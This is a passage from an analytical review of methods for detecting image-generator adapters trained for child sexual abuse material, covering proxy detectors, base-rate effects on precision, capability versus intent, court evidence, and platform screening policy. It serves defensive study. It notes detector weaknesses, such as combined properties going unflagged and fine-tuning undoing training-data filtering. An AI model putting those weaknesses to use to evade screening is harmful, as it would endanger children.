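CSAM combines two properties that researchers have detected separately. Africa and colleagues could tell adapters trained on children's faces from those trained on adults' faces, and Suriyakumar and colleagues could tell adult content from harmless content. A platform might therefore run a detector for each property and flag only the adapters that trigger both.

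Researchers can train both detectors lawfully and publish their data. Requiring both signals would reduce false alarms, because the combined false positive rate can't exceed the lower of the two separate rates. For example, an adapter for landscapes should trigger neither detector, and an adapter for family portraits should trigger only one.

Some evidence also suggests that a property remains visible when an adapter has learned other things. Africa and colleagues trained 90 adapters to see whether u₁, the leading output direction of each update, would reveal face pictures mixed into unrelated training images. When faces made up 5 to 10 percent of the images, u₁ separated the mixed adapters from the unmixed ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. At 50 percent, the separation was perfect. However, the two subjects appeared in different pictures in that test, and the difficult case for a proxy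 is one picture with both properties.

The objection to proxies is that the two properties may affect an adapter's weights differently in combination than separately. The age detector learned from synthetic faces, and the adult-content detector learned only from pictures of adults. Neither has been tested on adapters that differ from its training examples in the other property. If each detector caught 90 percent of the adapters that combine the two properties, both would flag between 80 and 90 percent of them. But the separate tests can't establish that 90 percent rate, because they include no adapters with both properties.

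Another difficulty, specific to u₁, is that it keeps only one direction per matrix, so if an adapter learned two properties, the weaker one might not show. Using several directions could help, but researchers would need to test this on combinations of properties.

A pair of detectors could also flag an adapter that is not specialized in CSAM. If an adapter were trained on lawful photographs of children and, separately, on lawful adult pictures, both detectors should flag it, even though none of its training images showed abuse. The adapter might still be dangerous, because a generator can sometimes combine properties it learned from different pictures, but that would be a capability rather than a specialization. Researchers therefore have to decide before a validation study whether flagging such an adapter counts as correct.

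Researchers could test the general idea with harmless properties. The face adapters of Han and colleagues are labelled for 40 attributes, so many adapters combine, say, gray hair and eyeglasses. Researchers could remove every adapter with both attributes from the training set, train a detector for each attribute on the rest, and test the detectors on the removed adapters. If recall fell sharply, proxies would look much less promising. If recall stayed high, that would support the general idea, although hair and glasses might combine more simply than age and sexual content.

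The classifier in the CSAM trial was trained on real CSAM adapters. Its results suggest, with wide confidence bounds, that a classifier can recognize the combination when it has examples of it, but they don't show that one trained only on proxies could do the same.

The organisations that took part could test this directly. Some of their CSAM adapters are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and Africa and colleagues have age detectors for both. Calculating u₁ requires no images or graphics processor, so the adapters could stay on the organisations' computers. The adapters for FLUX.1-dev would probably need a new detector, because the existing one is for FLUX.1-schnell and was trained on only 150 adapters. Africa and colleagues hope that law enforcement and platform safety teams will evaluate the method in more realistic settings, and they warn that success on proxies does not guarantee success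 on CSAM.

Until someone runs that test, a failure on a proxy is more informative than a success. A method that can't tell children's faces from adults' faces under controlled conditions is unlikely to handle a harder version of the task. Success on a proxy justifies testing the method on the real category, but the proxy score doesn't estimate how many CSAM adapters the method would catch.

### When the target is rare

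In many labelled tests, about half of the examples belong to the target category. On a model-sharing site, the proportion may be thousands of times smaller, so a flagged model would be less likely to belong to the category even if the method's error rates were the same as in the test.

Suppose a site receives 100,000 adapters, of which 20 are harmful, and a method catches all 20. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the method also flags about 1,000 harmless adapters, so only about 2 percent of its flags are correct. With a rate of 0.1 percent, it flags about 100 harmless adapters, and about 17 percent of its flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.02 percent, or one harmless adapter in 5,000.

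The general formula is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of uploads that are harmful, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate. When π is very small, F matters far more than R. If the method in the example caught only 10 of the 20 harmful adapters at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, its precision would still be about 9 percent, much higher than the 2 percent it had with perfect recall and a rate of 1 percent.

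The published false positive rates for CSAM are well above these levels. Suriyakumar and colleagues report a rate of 4.21 percent for harmless FLUX.1 adapters. At that rate, the hypothetical site would get about 4,200 false flags, and fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. Their classifier chose the most probable of three classes, so a stricter threshold might produce far fewer false flags. It might also miss some CSAM adapters, and they do not report how recall changes with the threshold.

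AUROC conceals the problem because it stays the same whether the site has 20 harmless adapters or 99,980. Two methods with the same AUROC can also differ greatly at the strict thresholds that a platform needs. Consider two invented methods, both with an AUROC of 0.99:

- With the first, every harmful adapter scores higher than 99 percent of the harmless ones but lower than the remaining 1 percent. To catch even one harmful adapter, the site has to accept about 1,000 false flags.
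- With the second, 99 percent of harmful adapters score higher than every harmless one, and the other 1 percent score lower than all of them. The site can catch almost every harmful adapter with no false flags.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across levels of recall. This measure is more sensitive to false flags, but it depends on the share of target adapters in the test. Their FLUX.1 comparison had 74 CSAM adapters and about 1,000 others, a share of about 7 percent, compared with 0.02 percent in the hypothetical example.

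A validation report should give the recall and false positive rate at a threshold chosen before the test, with a confidence interval and the number of adapters tested for each. It should state the expected precision for several plausible shares of harmful uploads, since nobody knows the true share. It should also give a separate false positive rate for the harmless adapters that are easiest to confuse with the target. For CSAM, those are adapters for lawful adult content and for lawful pictures of children. The report should include results for each base model and for withheld datasets, makers and time periods, and state how many uploads the method could not score.

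Recall is hard to measure because few target adapters are available, but measuring the false positive rate requires only harmless ones. If a method flags none of about 3,700 independent harmless adapters, the upper end of the 95 percent interval for its false positive rate is 0.1 percent. The largest abstention test by Africa and colleagues used 657 adapters, too few to establish a rate that low.

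A platform could estimate the false positive rate from its own unlabelled uploads. In the hypothetical example, a random sample of 10,000 uploads would contain about two harmful adapters. If the method flagged 100 uploads in that sample, nearly all of the flags would be false, so the false positive rate would be about 1 percent.

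## What a flagged adapter does and does not show

Even a correct flag is mainly evidence that someone trained the adapter on images from a certain category. This is easy to confuse with two other claims. One is that the base model can generate such images with the adapter attached, which is usually what platforms want to know. The other is that the adapter's maker intended this, and several of the new criminal laws depend on that intent.

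### Training, capability and intent

Suriyakumar et al. and Africa et al. train their classifiers on adapters labelled by the category of their training data. A high score therefore means that an adapter resembles others trained on that category. PAIA, the denoising-error test, comes somewhat closer to testing capability, but it only measures how fine-tuning changed the base model.

Any of the three claims can be true without the others. An adapter trained on pornography for a single step is specialized by definition, even if it generates almost the same images as the base model. Someone who collects training images from the web may include illegal ones without knowing it. Someone else may try to make a harmful adapter and fail.

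Suriyakumar and colleagues write that capability is not an intrinsic property of an adapter, because it depends on how people are likely to use it, so they limit themselves to training data. In a public account, Zewe quotes Suriyakumar as saying, less carefully, that platforms and police can now test "whether a model is capable of generating CSAM". The trial compared the classifier's results with labels for specialization and did not measure what the adapters could generate.

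This confusion is most dangerous when the result is negative. A low score may be a false negative. Even when it is correct, it means only that nobody trained this adapter on the category, and the adapted model may still be able to generate such images for other reasons.

### Capability from other sources

The ability to generate illegal images can come from the base model. A classifier compares adapters made for the same base model, so it learns nothing about abilities they all share. A watercolour adapter should get a low score even if its base model can generate illegal images, and adding the adapter probably won't remove that ability.

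Capability can also come from several components used together. Mai and colleagues describe investigators who seize a device with several models on it, none of which is clearly an illegal generator by itself. For example, an image editor and an adapter trained on one person's likeness may each have ordinary uses, but together they could produce intimate images of that person. Suriyakumar and colleagues exclude both such combinations and merged models from their definition of specialization.

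An examiner could load two adapters together and apply Gaussian probing to the result, although the published tests cover only single adapters. Testing every pair is manageable for a device with 12 adapters, which has 66 pairs, but not for a platform with 200,000, which has about 20 billion. According to Mai and colleagues, no established way exists to measure how much each component contributes to a combined capability.

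Finally, a model can combine concepts it learned from different pictures. In their experiment with hair colour and eyeglasses, Kale and colleagues varied the number of eyeglasses pictures in the training set. The share of generated images that showed a blond person wearing eyeglasses was about 0.1 percent with 750 of these pictures and 1.5 percent with 1,000.

In a second test, with black hair, Kale and colleagues steered the generator towards the combination. With only 64 eyeglasses pictures, about 9 percent of the generated images showed both properties, and with 250, 27 percent did. They describe the results without steering as propensity, meaning what a model tends to produce, and the results with steering as capability. The hair colour also changed between the tests, so steering may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that rarely produces a combination in normal use may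 be able to produce it often when someone tries.

### Removing children from the training data

AI companies recognise this risk in child-safety commitments published by Thorn, which mention models that combine adult content with non-sexual depictions of children. One proposed remedy is to remove pictures of children from a base model's training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests how much protection this gives.

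The researchers used a child wearing glasses as a lawful proxy, with the glasses standing in for sexual content. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways to find pictures of children. On a sample of about 10,000 captioned images, the best method found 93.9 percent of the pictures of children, but it also flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children.

Creţu and colleagues used this method to filter collections of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images. They estimate that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger. They then trained generators with the Stable Diffusion 1 design from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections, and asked people to judge the generated images.

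Filtering made the proxy, a child wearing glasses, only slightly harder to generate. For a 95 percent chance of getting at least one such image, a user needed 12 images from the model trained on the smaller filtered collection and 9 from the model trained on the other filtered collection, which implies that the proxy appeared in a little under a quarter of the first model's images and about 30 percent of the second's. The children also looked seven to eight years older than those from the unfiltered models. Fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of filtering.

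In a further experiment, Creţu and colleagues simulated a perfect filter by choosing a Pokémon character, Sprigatito, that was too new to appear in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training images. They could not get the model to draw Sprigatito by describing it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

If none of the 200 pictures showed glasses, a perfect screening method would correctly report that the adapter was not specialized in Sprigatito wearing glasses, even though the adapted model could generate that combination most of the time.

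The numbers may not carry over to CSAM, which Creţu and colleagues acknowledge is more complex than their proxy. The proxy always involves a face and usually a clothed person. The experiments show that a model can learn half of a combination through fine-tuning and draw the other half from its earlier training, but not how easily this happens with illegal content.

### Evidence for a court

Laws against image generators in England and Wales and in Texas depend on what the generator was made for. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions in England and Wales or the United States. They expect future cases to rely on circumstances such as where a file circulated, how people advertised it, and which prompts and filenames investigators found with it. Evidence of specialization would matter most where such evidence is missing, but nobody has established how much would prove intent.

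Mai and colleagues suggest two further kinds of evidence. Propensity, as in Kale and colleagues' experiment, is how readily a model produces the material compared with other content. Uplift is how much a tool adds to what people could already do. As an invented example, suppose a base model produces a certain lawful subject in 2 of 100 images and an adapter raises this to 60. Most of the adapted model's propensity would come from the adapter, which would support a claim that someone made the adapter to produce that subject.

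Measuring either one normally requires generating images, so for CSAM only an authorised body could do it. PAIA's comparison with the base model is similar to measuring uplift and doesn't require generating images. However, it measures denoising error, and a lower error can't be converted directly into a number of images.

Another approach is a membership inference test, which estimates whether a model trained on a particular image, often by checking whether the model handles that image unusually well. According to Mai and colleagues, these tests work better on small fine-tunes that have nearly memorised their training images, as many harmful adapters have. However, they don't yet work consistently at the very low false positive rates that a prosecution would require.

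A reliable match would be much stronger evidence than a category score, because it would connect the adapter to a specific illegal picture. But the examiner would need to have that picture already, so only hotlines and police could run the test, and they would miss an adapter trained on pictures they don't have. Methods that try to reconstruct training images don't need the original picture, but Kale and colleagues point out that current ones rely on prompting the model for CSAM.

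Some offences also require the depicted person to be real and identifiable, which a category classifier can't establish. Mai and colleagues cite a method that tests whether a model was trained on pictures of a particular person. A prosecutor might also have to show that the training pictures combined that person's identity with nudity or sexual content. Mai and colleagues regard showing this as an unsolved technical problem.

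### Image-editing models

Specialization is weaker evidence when the tool edits existing pictures. Nudification services turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude image, using steps that are also common in legitimate photo editors, such as replacing part of a picture. Mai and colleagues therefore ask how an app store could distinguish a nudification service from a general editor. Some services don't advertise that they make nude images, and some general editors can make them without special training.

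A Minnesota law covers what a service allows its users to do, whatever its makers intended. Under such a law, finding that nobody trained the model on nude images would not settle whether the service complies.

Editing models would also need a different screening procedure. They take a picture as input, usually with an instruction, but Gaussian probing supplies only noise, with no prompt. An examiner would have to choose a neutral input picture, and that choice might affect the result. The main tests of screening methods covered only text-to-image models, so the error rates from those tests do not apply to editing models. Kale and colleagues say that the assessment of video generators is also largely unexplored.

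### Screening before publication

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose that hosting platforms use a score to screen adapters before anyone can download them. Platforms currently act mostly after someone reports a model, according to Kale and colleagues, although some block files that appear on lists of known harmful models. These lists use cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies.

A platform cannot confirm a high score for suspected CSAM by generating images, because even harmless prompts might cause a strongly specialized adapter to produce illegal content. The platform can instead check the adapter's title, description, sample pictures and training record, look at the uploader's other files, and apply a second screening method. It can then refer the adapter to the police, who may be able to examine it further.

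A platform's best confirmation might be a match with an adapter that an authorised organisation has already verified. Africa and colleagues used u₁ to classify adapters, and rescaling and rounding barely affected its accuracy, so it could also help to find altered copies. They did not use it to match copies, so the rate of false matches would still need to be tested.

A flag could also change the platform's legal position. Once the UK offence of possessing an image generator is in force, a platform that keeps a flagged adapter would probably find it harder to claim that it had no reason to be suspicious, and might have to rely on the defence for preventing or detecting crime.

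Suriyakumar and colleagues call for human oversight but do not set out an appeal process. An uploader who believes a flag is wrong could offer the training images, but the platform would have to verify that the adapter was trained on them. It could, for example, repeat the training with the same images, settings and random seed, and compare the new adapter with the flagged one. A close match would be good evidence for the uploader, although differences in software and hardware might prevent an exact match.

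This appeal would not work for everyone. Many people don't keep their training images or a full record of their settings. The images may also be private, such as photographs of the uploader's own children, and a poor detector would be most likely to flag adapters trained on images like these. The platform would first need to check any submitted images for known CSAM, and have a legal procedure for dealing with whatever it found. An uploader who can't provide the images should at least be able to ask for a second person to review the case and for a different method to assess the file.

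### Ordering a review queue

A platform could also use the scores only to decide which reported adapters its staff examine first. A mistake would then usually cause a delay instead of a removal. Staff would still need other evidence to confirm a suspicion, and for CSAM they would face the same restrictions as before publication. They should also examine some low-scoring adapters at random, because otherwise the platform would not discover which harmful adapters the method misses.

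An uploader has little to appeal if the score affects only the order of review. But if the platform hides high-scoring adapters until they are reviewed, it should tell the uploader and set a deadline for its decision.

Some people will report an adapter because they believe it was made to produce intimate images of them. Mai and colleagues point out that platforms have no established way to verify these reports. A score for adult content does not identify a person, and generating images to check could create new intimate images of the person who complained. Testing the adapter with ordinary photographs of that person might show whether it has learned their likeness, but not whether its maker used sexual images. A platform could reasonably hide the adapter while it investigates and ask the uploader for evidence of the person's consent.

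### Correcting content tags

Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest using scores to correct uploaders' unreliable tags for adult content. This use is the easiest to check because, where adult images are lawful, a moderator can generate a few and look at them.

The uploader can appeal by supplying prompts and sample images that show what the adapter normally produces. Some disagreements will remain, because an adapter trained partly on adult pictures may produce mostly harmless ones. The platform has to decide whether its tags describe the training data or the usual output. If the adapter has learned a real person's likeness, moderators should not generate adult images to check the tag, because those could be intimate images made without consent.

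### Directing an investigation

Police could use a score to decide which of the many files on a seized device to examine first. The device may also contain the training images, captions or saved prompts, which would be better evidence of what someone did and why than the score would be. Where the law allows, police can also test the adapter by generating images.

If a defendant challenges a flag in court, their expert should be able to run the method on the same file and examine its error rates, including those for similar harmless adapters. This may conflict with the need to keep a detector's weaknesses secret. Mai and colleagues ask whether developers should release detectors openly or only to vetted parties, because offenders could learn from a published method how to avoid detection. A court could let an independent expert examine the method confidentially, but a conviction should not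 depend on a score that nobody outside the prosecution can test.

### Use by platforms and child-safety organisations

Neither Suriyakumar and colleagues nor Zewe names a platform or child-safety organisation that has deployed Gaussian probing. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that organisations "may" start to use it with Thorn, and Zewe describes what a platform "could" do. Africa and colleagues likewise present u₁ as a possible screening method.

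Suriyakumar and colleagues report that CivitAI's own web-based generator uses a form of concept unlearning, which changes a model's weights to suppress a concept. This does not affect the adapters that people download from the site, for which CivitAI relies on notifications from users and outside organisations. A Thorn checklist (2025) advises platforms to vet models for safety before hosting them, but this is not evidence that any platform screens adapters by their weights or activations.

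### Over-blocking and the choice of threshold

A platform worried about concept combination might block every adapter specialized in children, but that would also block adapters for family portraits and children's books. Blocking every adapter that has learned nudity would affect lawful adult artists and perhaps medical illustrators. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automated filtering could drift towards censorship without clear policies and human oversight.

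They reply that people must decide which behaviour is unacceptable before a classifier can enforce the decision. For example, a platform might allow some adult content but have no tolerance for anything sexual involving minors. That policy still doesn't determine the classifier's threshold, because a platform that acted on every score above zero would have to block almost everything.

A platform can derive a threshold by comparing the harm of the two possible mistakes. If it considers missing one harmful adapter k times as bad as wrongly acting against a harmless one, it should act when the probability that an adapter is harmful exceeds

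1 / (1 + k)

If the platform would accept delaying up to 99 harmless adapters for a day to avoid publishing one harmful one, it should delay any adapter whose probability of being harmful is above 1 percent. A permanent ban does more harm to an innocent uploader, so it should require a higher probability. For example, if the platform would accept banning at most four innocent uploaders to stop one harmful one, it should ban only when the probability is above 20 percent. These probabilities must account for how rare harmful adapters are on the site, which a classifier's raw score usually doesn't.

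The calculation makes the value judgement explicit, but it doesn't determine what k should be. That decision belongs to the platform, and to lawmakers where the law sets limits. The platform should also publish its rules and how often reviewers overturn flags.

Human review helps only if the reviewer has evidence that the classifier lacked. For lawful adult content, the reviewer can look at generated images, but for suspected CSAM, a reviewer who has only a score and a title has little basis for overruling the classifier. Platforms therefore need an authorised organisation that can examine disputed adapters and return a decision within a reasonable time.
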